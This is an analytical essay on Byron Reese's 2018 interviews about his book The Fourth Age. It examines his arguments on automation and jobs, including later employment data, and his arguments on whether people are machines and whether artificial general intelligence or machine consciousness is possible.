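# Byron Reese's 2018 interviews and talks about The Fourth Age

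## The book, the interviews and the three questions

Byron Reese is a technology entrepreneur and author from Texas. In 2018 he was chief executive and publisher of Gigaom, a company that researches new technology for business customers, and he hosted *Voices in AI*, a podcast of interviews with people who work in artificial intelligence. His book *The Fourth Age: Smart Robots, Conscious Computers, and the Future of Humanity* came out on 24 April 2018, according to NetGalley's advance-reader listing, *The Fourth Age* (2018). He spent much of the rest of that year discussing it on podcasts and radio, in magazines and at a university event. Hosts mostly asked whether automation would destroy jobs, whether anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, and whether such a machine would be conscious or dangerous.

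Reese came to these subjects from business. On Seedcamp's *This Much I Know* (2018), the podcast of a firm that invests in young AI companies, he said that he grew up on a small farm in east Texas, studied economics and business at Rice University in Houston, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1990s to get into technology. According to Radio New Zealand's programme note *Byron Reese* (2018), he founded and sold two companies, Hot Data and PageWise. Gigaom, like Forrester and Gartner, has analysts who write reports for executives who cannot keep up with every new product. Reese had also written *Infinite Progress*, in which he argued that the internet and technology would end disease, poverty, hunger and war. He already had a public record as an optimist when he began to present himself as a neutral guide to the debate about AI.

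### The four ages

The title of *The Fourth Age* comes from Reese's scheme of history. He defines technology as "knowledge that magnifies human ability", as he told Andrew Foerch of *trajectory* magazine. Foerch's article, *How AI Will Make Everybody—and Everything—Smarter*, gives a bullhorn and a forklift among the examples. Reese thinks most inventions leave human life much as it was. People five thousand years ago had schools, governments, gossip and weddings where guests threw rice. In the book, he argues that "things have only really changed three times in human history", each time because a group of related technologies altered people permanently.

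Reese dates the first age to about 100,000 years ago, with fire and language. Cooking let people get more calories from food, which fed bigger brains, and those brains produced language, which allowed ten people to coordinate against a mammoth. The second age began 10,000 years ago with agriculture. Farmers had to stay in one place, so they built cities, where people grew richer by dividing their labour. Organised warfare and slavery also date from then, in Reese's account. The third age began about 5,000 years ago with writing and the wheel, which let rulers issue laws, move people and collect taxes across a nation-state. In the fourth age, which Reese believes is now beginning, people hand over thinking to computers and physical work to robots.

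Reese admitted to Foerch that the dividing lines are a little arbitrary. Steam power, electricity and the internet do not get their own ages. Frank Diana (2018), in *The Fourth Age*, an admiring summary of the book, mentions his own rival scheme with two turning points, farming and industry, the second of which Reese leaves off his list. Little in the interviews depends on the number of ages, though. Reese concludes from the history that technology has, on balance, made people better off, and he returns to that claim whenever a host raises unemployment or danger.

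### Where Reese spoke

The interviews began within days of publication. Robert Ballecer's *Byron Reese* (2018), an episode of the technology show *Triangulation*, appeared on 27 April. NonProphets recorded *The Fourth Age (Byron Reese Interview)* (2018) on 2 May and published a timed list of its topics, which gives some idea of what interviewers cared about. The hosts spent fourteen minutes on whether automation would cause unemployment, more than six on inequality, ten on consciousness and free will, and about three on where fears of AI come from.

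In July, Debra Ruh, whose daughter has Down syndrome, asked Reese on her podcast *Human Potential at Work* what AI would mean for workers with disabilities. In *Who's Afraid of General AI?*, an interview for the engineering magazine *Design News*, Chris Wiltz (2018) pressed him harder on what it would take to build a thinking machine. Carrie Lynn Evans interviewed him in *Byron Reese, "The Fourth Age"* for the New Books Network, a site for conversations with authors.

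Reese also gave a keynote in Madison for the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), which manages patents for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Tom Still interviewed him beforehand for *Fear of technology not new, but history says humans prevail* (2018), and an Xconomy writer interviewed him for *Ahead of WARF Keynote, Gigaom's Reese Talks Academia's Startup Push* (2018).

| Date in 2018 | Programme or event | Host or interviewer | Form | What the host asked about |
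|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | *Triangulation* | Ballecer | Recording | How AI and automation will change the world for the better |
| 2 May | NonProphets | Atief, Robert and Scott | Recording | Unemployment, inequality, skills, fear of AI, consciousness |
| July | *Human Potential at Work* | Ruh | Full transcript | Jobs, disability, ageing, advice to workers |
| 6 August | *Design News* | Wiltz | Edited text | Whether and how anyone could build an AGI |
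| 8 September | *Saturday Morning*, RNZ | RNZ | Recording | The new book on AI |
| October | New Books Network | Evans | Recording | The book and its questions |
| 11 October (transcript) | *This Much I Know*, Seedcamp | Carlos Espinal | Full transcript | Futurism, AGI, inequality, science fiction, changes of mind |
| 17 October | WARF Innovation Day | None | Talk, with quotations beforehand in Still and Xconomy | Automation and jobs; universities and start-ups |
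| Undated | *trajectory* | Foerch | Text | History, jobs, skills, superhuman machines |

Xconomy's article of 12 October dates the keynote to the following Wednesday, the 17th, and Still gives the same date. WARF later reported that more than 300 people attended. The *trajectory* interview is undated, but Foerch describes Reese as chief executive of Gigaom and *The Fourth Age* as his latest book, so it dates from 2018 or soon after. The fullest written records of Reese's arguments are his conversations with Ruh, Wiltz, Espinal and Foerch.

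### "They believe different things"

Reese says in all four that the book began because he kept meeting well-informed people who could not agree. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had warned about AI, while others, many of them practitioners, thought the warnings too silly to rebut and compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some forecasters expected permanent unemployment and others a shortage of workers. Reese's explanation, as he put it to Wiltz, is that "it's not that they know different things; it's that they believe different things."

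The beliefs he has in mind are about people rather than technology. Reese told Espinal that Musk has no private information, and is alarmed about AI because he sees the world, and therefore the brain, as wholly mechanical. Readers who can find the assumption behind a headline can ask whether they share it. Reese said they may still be afraid of AI when they finish the book, but they will know why Musk fears it.

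Reese told Wiltz that he had reduced the debate to three questions. How will automation affect employment? Can anyone build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how hard would it be? Can computers be alive and conscious? With Ruh, he gave the second question as whether AI will take over the world. That is a different question, since someone might expect AGI to be built and still expect it to be harmless.

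The book asks its readers three other questions. In *The Big Questions*, a series of excerpts that Gigaom published, Reese (2018) first asks whether the universe is made of matter alone or of matter and something else. The second question is whether people are machines, animals or something more, which Reese calls "humans", and the third is what the self is. The idea is that a reader's answers to these old philosophical questions will largely determine their answers to the modern ones. If people are machines, engineers should in time be able to build a mechanical person and then a better one, but if people are more than machines, perhaps engineers never will.

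Reese also thinks that people misunderstand each other because the term "AI" covers two technologies. *Narrow AI* does one kind of job, such as filtering spam, steering a car or setting a thermostat. It finds patterns in data about the past and projects them forward. An *AGI* would be as versatile as a human being, and his usual examples are Commander Data from *Star Trek* and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. He told Ruh that engineers know how to make narrow AI but don't know how to make an AGI. He regularly asked guests on *Voices in AI* whether narrow AI would develop into AGI, and he told Foerch that he estimated about 60 percent said no.

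Reese warns that any narrow AI system relies on the future being like the past. That is safe for cats, which look the same from one year to the next, but software trained on ten-year-old photographs of mobile phones would fail badly on new ones. He told Espinal that data has a "best-by" date, which he put at centuries for chess and perhaps a year for phones.

But the definition combines doing only one kind of task with learning from past data, and a system can do one without the other. The large language models behind present-day chatbots learn from past data but do many kinds of task, so they don't fit comfortably into either of Reese's categories. That makes it harder to argue from the limits of narrow AI in 2018 to the limits of learning from past data.

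### Does the book keep its author's opinions out?

Reese presented the book as a guide that gives no verdict. He told Espinal that its value is that "it never actually tells you what I think", and he said much the same to Ruh and Foerch. He did give his views when asked, saying that he expected no mass unemployment, saw no evidence that anyone could build an AGI, and was an optimist. He had left these answers out of the book because he thought them useless to the reader, who already has a view on whether human beings are machines. "Who cares whether I think I'm a machine?" he asked. Espinal objected that Reese was highly qualified to give an opinion. Reese replied that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are also highly qualified, and they flatly disagree with each other.

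This is a reasonable ground for withholding a verdict, but a writer who withholds one can still favor one side. Espinal told Reese that the book seemed "built from a position of optimism" and that its tone was giving away his view of human nature. Reese agreed at once. The publisher advertises this optimism too, with one endorsement that calls the book "certainly optimistic" and another in which Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, says Reese "reveals himself to be an optimist". Ruh praised Reese for giving no opinion, and in the same conversation said that his examples disproved some of the doom and gloom.

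Some of the leaning comes from the choice of images. AI and Faith's review, *The Fourth Age*, retells a story from the book about the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members had watched American planes deliver goods during the Second World War and built bamboo runways to bring them back. Reese asks whether people who hope to build a conscious computer are making the same mistake. The question is fair, but the comparison raises the possibility of self-deception only for the builders. The reviewer took it that way, writing that most of the world sees such scientists as members of a deluded cult. The multiple-choice answers also lean slightly, since few readers offered "machine", "animal" or "human" will want to turn down "human".

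The claim of neutrality holds for the three philosophical questions, in the limited sense that Reese announces no answer to them, but he does argue for a particular view of history in the book.

### Do experts disagree only in their beliefs?

Reese is right that the argument that AGI must be possible rests on a belief about human nature. He said he had been much more inclined to expect AGI before he wrote the book, and that writing it showed him this was "less a technological opinion and more a metaphysical opinion". Someone who thinks the mind is more than physical has a reason to doubt that AGI is possible, and new products won't remove that reason.

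The frame is much worse at explaining why *experts* disagree, and the best evidence against it comes from Reese himself. He told Ruh about an online survey in which some 90 percent of respondents from the Bay Area, whom he took to be technologists, said they were machines. A self-selected online survey is weak evidence, but he also told Espinal that the mechanical view was the majority view and that doubters like himself were an extremely small minority in AI. If nearly everyone in the field shares the belief, it can't explain why they disagree.

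The computer scientist Pedro Domingos is hard to classify for the same reason. Diana's summary of the book lists him with Zuckerberg and Andrew Ng among those who find the fear of AI far-fetched. Yet Reese told Wiltz that Domingos believes in a "master algorithm", a single learning method that could take in the internet and become a general intelligence. Domingos and Musk both expect that machines can become generally intelligent, but only Musk is frightened. They must therefore disagree about something else, perhaps how such a machine would behave or how well people could control it.

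Timing raises the same problem. Among guests who expected an AGI, Reese heard estimates from five years to 500, which he compared to a dry cleaner promising a shirt in five to 500 days. The range suggests that nobody knew. But these guests all agreed that AGI was possible, so their differences must have come from how they judged the evidence about technical obstacles and the rate of progress, even if that evidence was thin.

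Reese's own way of arguing suggests the same thing. He told Wiltz that none of the people who say AI will take over the world work in the field, and that those who do work in it are busy getting software to tell "eight" from "H". This argument assumes that insiders know something outsiders don't, which the frame denies. He also complained to Espinal that he could not find a chatbot able to say whether a nickel or the sun is bigger. Today's chatbots answer that easily, so anyone who took the failure as a sign of how far off AGI was should reconsider, whatever they believe about souls.

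The AI and Faith reviewer takes the frame further than Reese usually did and concludes that the case for or against AGI is not about scientific projections. If so, no experiment could count for either side. But when Reese was asked for his own view, he said he saw no evidence for AGI, which leaves open the possibility that some might turn up.

The frame helps least with jobs. The belief that people are machines bears on the forecast that computers will eventually do every kind of work better than any person, but it has little to do with whether a cashier who loses a job next year will find another. Economists who agree about the mind can still disagree about that, because they differ on how quickly workers can change occupations and how quickly employers create new ones. When hosts asked Reese about it, he answered with economic history.

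## Jobs: why Reese expected no mass unemployment

When hosts asked whether robots would take people's jobs, Reese usually began by describing three forecasts. In one, machines take over the work that needs little training, and the people who did it can't compete for other jobs. They become a permanent underclass in something like an endless Great Depression. In another, which Reese told Ruh was common in Silicon Valley, computers eventually learn any new skill faster than people do. They then become better pilots, architects, actors and politicians, so nobody's job is safe. In the third, unemployment doesn't rise for long, because better tools make workers more productive and people find more for one another to do.

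Reese told Foerch he felt strongly that this last forecast was the most accurate. He still held that view the following spring, when he told TechRepublic (2019) that robots would not take over most jobs.

### From productivity to promotions

Reese argues that technology lets workers produce more, and that pay rises with output. Someone who makes a vase out of clay adds value to the clay, and in Reese's account that added value is the person's wage. A forklift operator earns more than a labourer who carries bricks on his back because the operator moves more bricks. On this view the number of jobs isn't fixed, because anyone who can add value to something can create a job.

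The rest of Reese's case is the job-ladder argument, which he repeated in almost the same words to several hosts. He told Ruh that people object that technology creates jobs for geneticists and destroys jobs for order-takers at McDonald's, and ask whether he really thinks the order-taker will become a geneticist. Reese said that a college biology professor will become the geneticist instead, a high-school biology teacher will get the professor's job, the high school will hire its substitute teacher full time, and so on down the ladder. His argument therefore depends on whether everybody can do a job slightly harder than the one they have now. Reese thinks they can, so each time technology creates a wonderful new job, "everybody gets a promotion". He credits this process with 250 years of full employment and rising wages in the United States.

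This is a fair answer to the objection as people usually put it, since no order-taker has to become a geneticist. But it doesn't work as an argument about the number of jobs. Suppose restaurants get rid of 100 order-takers and laboratories create 20 posts for geneticists. Twenty professors become geneticists, 20 schoolteachers become professors, 20 substitutes get permanent posts and 20 order-takers become substitute teachers. There are 80 promotions, but 80 order-takers are still out of work. Adding steps to the chain would create more promotions but no more openings for order-takers, because each person who moves up fills one vacancy and leaves another.

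Reese's question about slightly harder jobs is about whether people are able to do them. Even if all 100 order-takers were able to teach, 80 of them would still find no teaching job and would need jobs from another source.

### Where the other 80 jobs would come from

Reese's article *Artificial Intelligence Will Be the Greatest Jobs Engine* has his clearest explanation of how technology could create jobs. He argues that technology lowers costs, and people respond by buying more of the cheaper thing or spending the savings on something else. His example is the cash machine, which looked certain to replace bank tellers. It made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. He expected the same to happen with translation. Once software made simple translation nearly free, companies would do more business abroad and need people to translate the difficult documents.

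Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the restaurants' 100 order-takers cost $30,000 a year and the machines that replace them all cost $500,000 a year. The restaurants would save $2.5 million a year. Suppose they pass all of it on in lower prices and their customers spend it elsewhere. If every dollar went on wages at $30,000 a job, it would pay for 83 jobs, just enough for the 80 people left over. If only half went on wages, it would pay for about 42 jobs, and 38 people would still be looking for work. This isn't a forecast, because the restaurants' spending on machines also supports some work. But the result depends heavily on whether prices fall and on whether people or machines make what customers buy next.

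Reese's main support for expecting enough new demand was the history of the web browser. Mosaic, the browser that opened the web to ordinary users, was 25 years old in 2018. He asked Ruh to imagine telling someone at its launch that two billion people would one day be online. Reese argued that a farsighted person would have correctly predicted trouble for travel agents, stockbrokers, newspapers and the Yellow Pages, but nobody would have predicted Google, eBay, Etsy, Airbnb or Uber. He estimated that connecting computers had created $25 trillion in wealth. He thought AI would do more, because he believed it makes everyone smarter.

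I think this example is best read as a warning about a bias. People can name the jobs a technology will destroy, because those jobs already exist, but they can't yet name the jobs it will create, so any list made in advance will look too gloomy. That's a good reason to distrust a forecast that consists of such a list, but it doesn't show how many jobs to expect. Reese's own remark to Seedcamp that Google and Facebook had produced 12 billionaires suggests that wealth is a poor guide to that number. The new businesses of the 1990s also needed people to write their software and answer their customers. The Silicon Valley forecast is that the next new businesses won't need people for such work, and the history of tools that did only some things can't rule that out.

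### Pizza robots and the half-life of a job

Reese countered the Silicon Valley forecast with a story. A salesman sells a pizza restaurant two robots, one to cook and one to wait at tables. The waiter understands 30 languages and can handle an order with different toppings on each half. Then somebody spills a drink, and the robot can only show the customer where the mop is. Two boy scouts ask whether something is wrong with a pipe on the roof, and the robots can't answer. A customer dies of a heart attack, and the waiter, mistaking him for a sleeping customer, keeps poking him and asking him to wake up. Two boys in Richard Nixon masks order a pizza with no crust to ruin the oven, and the system eventually identifies Nixon as a bad customer and bans him from every restaurant in the chain.

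Reese argued that a waiter does thousands of things that aren't in the job description. He also rejected the phrase "low-skilled" because, in his view, an untrained person can already do a vast number of things well, and a highly skilled person can do all of those plus something like estate planning.

The story makes a good case that a restaurant needs some people. But a restaurant with ten employees could automate the ordering and most of the cooking, and keep two people to deal with spills, plumbing problems and heart attacks. Eight jobs would disappear even though no machine could do the whole of any one of them. The story is also hard to reconcile with the job ladder, in which the order-taker is Reese's standard example of a job that technology destroys.

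Reese was not sorry to see such jobs go. He told Seedcamp that if a machine could in theory do a job, making a person do it is "dehumanizing", because it uses the person as a stand-in for a machine. But someone who loses dull work and finds no other job is not obviously better off, so this argument depends on his forecast of no mass unemployment and can't be used to support it.

Reese also told Seedcamp that half of all jobs vanish every 40 or 50 years. He said he had tried hard to work out this "half-life" but didn't explain how he did it. If it's roughly right, between 1.4 and 1.7 percent of jobs disappear each year. If people work for about 40 years, around 2.5 percent of them retire each year, so employers could shed all of those jobs just by not replacing people who leave. That would explain how so much work could vanish with so little unemployment, but it would also mean that most of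 the adjustment falls on young people looking for a first job.

Reese told Still that the move to steam took a few decades, and that he had no reason to think AI was more likely to eliminate jobs than earlier technologies. A few decades is long enough for a generation of workers to retire. If AI instead removed half of all jobs in ten years, nearly 7 percent of the remaining jobs would disappear each year, too many for retirement to absorb.

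### Two figures that don't hold up

Reese told Foerch that, outside the Great Depression, American unemployment had "always been between five and 10 percent" for 250 years. In his own article he wrote, more carefully, "almost all that time". Neither version is right. The official monthly rate was around 4 percent throughout 2018, when he gave these interviews. It was below 3 percent for much of 1953, reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982, and went above 14 percent in April 2020. No government survey measured it monthly before 1940, but economists estimate that it was above 10 percent for several years in the 1890s. An unemployment rate for 1776 would mean very little, because most workers then were farmers or enslaved people.

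The errors barely weaken his conclusion. Rates below 5 percent are better than he claimed, and the peaks came with financial panics, high interest rates and a pandemic, not new machines. A larger problem is that the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Someone who loses a job to a machine and then retires early or takes a worse job isn't counted as unemployed. A steady rate is therefore good evidence against mass unemployment but very weak evidence that everyone moved up to a better job.

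The other figure is 47 percent, which newspapers often reported as the share of jobs that automation would eliminate. Reese told Ruh that the two Oxford researchers who produced it had expressly declined to predict how many jobs would go, and had found that machines could do 47 percent of the *things people do* in their jobs. He is right that they made no such prediction. In the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, the researchers repeat that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and that they gave no timetable.

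He is wrong about the tasks. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated a probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations and concluded that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk". Their method confirms that they meant jobs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers looked at the task descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each whole occupation 1 if a machine could do it and 0 if not. The blog emptywheel (2017) quotes their explanation of this step. A statistical model then extended those judgements to the remaining occupations.

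Reese could have made a better objection by accepting that the 47 percent referred to jobs and disputing the labels. Giving a whole occupation a single 1 or 0 ignores all the odd things people do at work, which is the point of his pizza story. Instead, he repeated the misreading some years later in an interview with the Virginia Economic Review, a magazine published by the state's economic development agency.

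### What the hosts asked

Ruh asked about people like her daughter. She had often heard that AI would take jobs from workers with disabilities in particular, and she mentioned a National Science Foundation grant for research into which jobs people with intellectual disabilities might lose and whether technology could help them instead. Reese answered that technology empowers people at every level of skill. He said that finding work for people with various kinds of challenges would have been far harder a thousand or five thousand years ago.

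That's probably true, but it compares the present with antiquity, and Ruh was asking about the next few years. The job ladder is weakest here because it assumes everyone can do something a little harder, and some of the workers Ruh had in mind may not be able to. Reese's comment to Foerch that smart tools help their users and can make them experts at once would have been a more useful reply. If so, a job could get easier as its product got better. Ruh's own examples, speech-to-text software and driverless cars for people who can't drive to work, were tools of this kind. She agreed with Reese and didn't press him.

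The Seedcamp hosts pressed Reese harder. He had named *Star Trek* as his favourite picture of the future, and they asked who would own the replicators, the machines that make anything on demand. That future would be much less cheerful if only a few people owned them or the robots. Reese accepted that technology tends to produce more very rich people, because it lets one person affect so many lives. But he called income inequality "a distraction". He cares about how many people are poor and how many have a good life, and he would gladly accept more billionaires in exchange for medical care for everyone. He added that technology gets cheaper, and that ordinary people now own phones nobody could have bought 20 years earlier. He conceded that some things remain unaffordable, such as a $100,000 treatment for hepatitis C.

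Falling prices are a real benefit, but a cheap phone doesn't help someone who has lost their wages pay the rent. Ownership matters for the jobs forecast as well as for fairness. In the restaurant example, new jobs appear because customers get the savings and spend them. If the owners keep the savings, the number of new jobs depends on what they do with the money.

Reese later moved somewhat towards the hosts' position. In about 2021, he told the Virginia Economic Review that when software lets an hourly-paid supermarket checker serve twice as many customers, the checker's pay does not double. "Whoever owns the technology generally gets to pocket the increases," he said, and he called this problematic. This is hard to reconcile with his forklift example, in which the operator's higher output was supposed to bring a higher wage. If the checker example is right, higher productivity raises wages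 only for workers who can claim a share of the gains. Reese still expected full employment, and even a growing shortage of people.

### What had happened by 2026

Reese's main forecast has held so far. The best data on the United States come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent at these firms overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses.

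The results are quite different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed group 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young people into the exposed occupations, not dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more as a help.

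Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown AI to be the cause. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 points once they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. The drop may shrink because something else has hurt young graduates, or because AI is best at the kind of thing graduates learn, in which case the control removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

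Evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But employers were also ending fewer contracts, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

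Canada is the main reason for caution. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explains why young Canadians are struggling to find work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) put overall Canadian unemployment at 6.4 percent in November, down 0.3 points from the month before.

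None of this looks like mass unemployment, so Reese was right on that point and the gloomier forecasters were wrong, at least about the first eight years. His prediction about the job ladder has been less accurate. He expected technology to remove jobs at the bottom, such as taking orders, and to move everyone up. In the American data, beginners in fields like software and customer service are losing ground while their experienced colleagues keep their jobs. If employers stop hiring beginners in a profession, they will eventually have nobody to promote. Reese's article had named customer service representatives and web developers among the occupations that would grow because of AI. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, identifies customer service as one of two occupations exposed to AI where employment of older workers has held steady or grown while young workers have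 lost out.

Later research also complicates Reese's advice to workers. He told Ruh that the great skill of the future was teaching yourself new things, by looking up an unfamiliar term on Wikipedia and following the links. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations that rely on this kind of knowledge, which people can write down and learn from a text. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge acquired through practice.

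DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms' use of AI is still modest and recent. In 2018 the hosts of NonProphets asked Reese why computers had done so little for measured productivity, and the same question now applies to AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, carried out between February and April. About two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those had seen any gain in productivity. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. They don't expect to cut their prices much, which counts against Reese's argument, because he relied on lower prices to give customers the money that would pay for the new jobs.

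## Whether people are machines, and whether machines could think or feel

Reese expected people to keep finding work partly because he doubted that computers would ever do everything a person can. Most of the AI researchers he interviewed disagreed, and he thought this was because they took it for granted that people are machines.

In March 2020, on the anthropology podcast *This Anthro Life*, Reese set out the argument of those who believe people are machines. They hold that a person, including the mind and consciousness, is a mechanism. Engineers can in principle build any mechanism, so someday they will build a mechanical person. Two years later they will have one twice as good, and two years after that it will double again. The version he gave Seedcamp in 2018 starts from a single brain cell. If scientists learn what a neuron does, they can model one in a computer, then model how it exchanges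 signals with its neighbours, then run a hundred billion of them together and get a human mind. They need to understand only the physics of the cell, not thought itself. Reese called this logic "seemingly ironclad".

The argument has other gaps. If people are wholly physical, a mechanical person is possible in principle, but engineers may still never build one. The atmosphere obeys the laws of physics too, and nobody can forecast next year's weather day by day. The step from a mechanical person to a better one is also doubtful. A copied brain might think faster on faster hardware, but engineers who had copied a mind without understanding it wouldn't know what to change to make it wiser.

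Reese's own reply was that we don't understand what we would be copying. He said nobody knows how the brain encodes a thought, or how it gives rise to a mind, by which he meant all the abilities that seem too much for an organ, such as a sense of humour. He said nobody knows how people come to be conscious either, or even what a scientific answer would look like. Human beings are the only example of general intelligence, so Reese was "unconvinced that we can ever build something like this". He said this conclusion needed no appeal to spiritualism.

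The argument also needs the premise that people can't build what they don't understand, which is false in general. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and farmers bred dogs and wheat without knowing any genetics. Reese came close to giving a counterexample when he told Wiltz that an AGI, if one is possible, "will have to be evolved". Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it worked. Training a neural network is a little like this, because engineers choose a goal and a procedure for adjusting the network but don't write the rules it ends up following. So although Reese's premises are a good reason to doubt that anyone could design an AGI on paper, they are a poor reason to doubt that anyone will ever produce one.

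### How sure was he?

Reese answered more firmly in some interviews than in others. When Foerch asked whether he believed humans would ever create a machine as intelligent as a person, he said "I do not." He told Ruh that if there is something in people that isn't mechanical, "you cannot make a mechanical human". He was milder with Wiltz and Seedcamp, saying he saw no evidence for AGI but didn't disbelieve in it. In 2020 he sided with the 5 percent of his podcast guests who don't think people are machines, but added that he didn't know they weren't.

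These answers are closer than they sound. Foerch had asked what Reese believed, and someone who is merely unconvinced can truthfully say that he doesn't believe it. When Reese told Ruh "cannot", his claim was conditional. But he also predicted to Foerch that a line drawn from the abacus through the calculator to the iPhone would never arrive at a human being.

Some of the variation comes from conflating three claims. Reese said that nobody knew how to build an AGI, which almost everyone in the field accepted in 2018. He sometimes suggested that nobody ever would, and he doubted that a machine could be conscious. On *This Anthro Life*, he tied all three claims to whether people are machines. If they aren't, he said, no machine will ever be conscious or do what people do, and if they are, general intelligence is inevitable.

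Whether people are machines doesn't settle whether machines could do everything people do. Even if people have immaterial souls, calculators still do arithmetic better than they do, and drafting a contract or proving a theorem may not require a soul. If people are machines, copying them could still be too hard or too expensive.

Much depends on whether ability requires consciousness, and Reese gave an example suggesting that it often doesn't. He described to Seedcamp driving for miles while "spaced out" and then coming to with no memory of the road. In his view, the driver had navigated traffic intelligently while hardly experiencing anything. Reese thought this might be the limit for machines, because a driver in that state doesn't write a new poem. But the driver may have been conscious throughout and formed no memories. If Reese's interpretation is correct, a great deal of skilled work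 needs little or no awareness, and only creative work is left in doubt.

### What the polls can support

Reese cited informal polls as evidence that the public was divided. In the online survey he described to Ruh, most Bay Area respondents said they were machines, but 90 percent of the other respondents said they weren't. By 2020 he had asked more than a hundred podcast guests whether anyone would build a general intelligence, and about 95 percent said yes. The investor Esther Dyson was one of the few who said no, arguing that machines don't have souls. Reese also recalled that his book editor, in a margin note on the passage about people who think they are machines, asked whether anybody really believed it.

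The gap is wide enough that even a bad sample is some evidence that technologists and other people answer the question differently, though it doesn't show who is right. The exact percentages mean little, because the survey's respondents selected themselves and Reese and his staff picked the podcast guests. The 90 percent who refused the label "machine" needn't all believe in something beyond physics. The word is loaded, and someone who thinks a person is made only of ordinary matter might still refuse it.

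He told Foerch that about 60 percent of guests didn't think narrow AI would grow into AGI. If that figure and the 95 percent describe roughly the same guests, at least 55 percent expected an AGI but thought the existing technology wouldn't lead to it. Their doubt about the existing technology is a judgement about engineering and has little to do with their views of the soul.

Researchers are less united about consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100. These numbers don't contradict Reese's, which are about AGI, but they do suggest that many experts treat the two questions separately.

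### The worm and the fly

Reese's favourite evidence against the neuron-by-neuron plan came from the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and which he described as about as long as a hair is wide. The OpenWorm project set out to model those neurons in a computer and reproduce the behaviour of a real worm. Reese told both Wiltz and Seedcamp that after 20 years the project's members still didn't know whether this was possible. If nobody can simulate 302 neurons, proposals to simulate a hundred billion seem unrealistic.

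The figure of 20 years is wrong. Biologists published the worm's genome in 1998, but OpenWorm only began in 2011. The example is still striking, because biologists had mapped the worm's wiring by 1986. A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one affects the next, so modellers have to estimate many of those strengths.

Researchers have since got further than Reese's account suggests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues linked a model of the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards food much as real worms do (*An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, 2024). Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain, using very simple model neurons (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). When they activated the sugar-sensing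 neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Neither model is a full copy of an animal, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

The worm also has less to do with AGI than Reese implied. He said on *This Anthro Life* that hardly anything learned about human reasoning had been useful in AI. If that's right, AI doesn't advance by copying brains, so the difficulty of copying a worm's brain doesn't hold it back.

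### The trout, the nickel and Dr. Smith

When discussing machine learning, Reese asked Wiltz to imagine a trout in a river and an identical trout in a bottle of formaldehyde, and asked whether they weigh the same, are the same temperature and smell the same. People answer at once, though they have probably never seen such a thing, because they combine what they know about fish, rivers and laboratories. Reese called this transfer learning and thought it was "the whole ball of wax". He said, "I don't think you can machine learn your way to transfer learning", because a fish has too many attributes and the world has too many combinations of them.

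Reese used the story of Dr. Smith to show how much background knowledge is needed to understand a simple story. Dr. Smith is at his favourite restaurant when he takes a phone call, looks worried and runs out without paying. Asked whether the owners will call the police, a person guesses that a doctor has had an emergency, that the owners know him, and that he'll pay next time. Reese used the question of whether a nickel or the sun is bigger to make a cruder point, that the chatbots of 2018 lacked even the most basic knowledge. He guessed that a program could get as far as identifying both as round.

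Reese also complained that the two voice assistants on his desk gave different answers to the same questions. When he asked how many hours there are in a year, one used the calendar year and the other used the solar year. When he asked who designed the American flag, one named Betsy Ross and the other named the man who designed the 50-star version. Each answer was defensible, but a person would have asked which year or which flag he meant.

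Present-day language models answer the questions about the trout and Dr. Smith as easily as the one about the nickel. Reese's examples may have been in their training text, but the models can also handle versions with a frog instead of the trout and vinegar instead of the formaldehyde. They can also ask for clarification, though they don't always do so when they should. Reese had noticed the change starting by March 2020, when he said that "up until recently" no chatbot had got past the nickel question.

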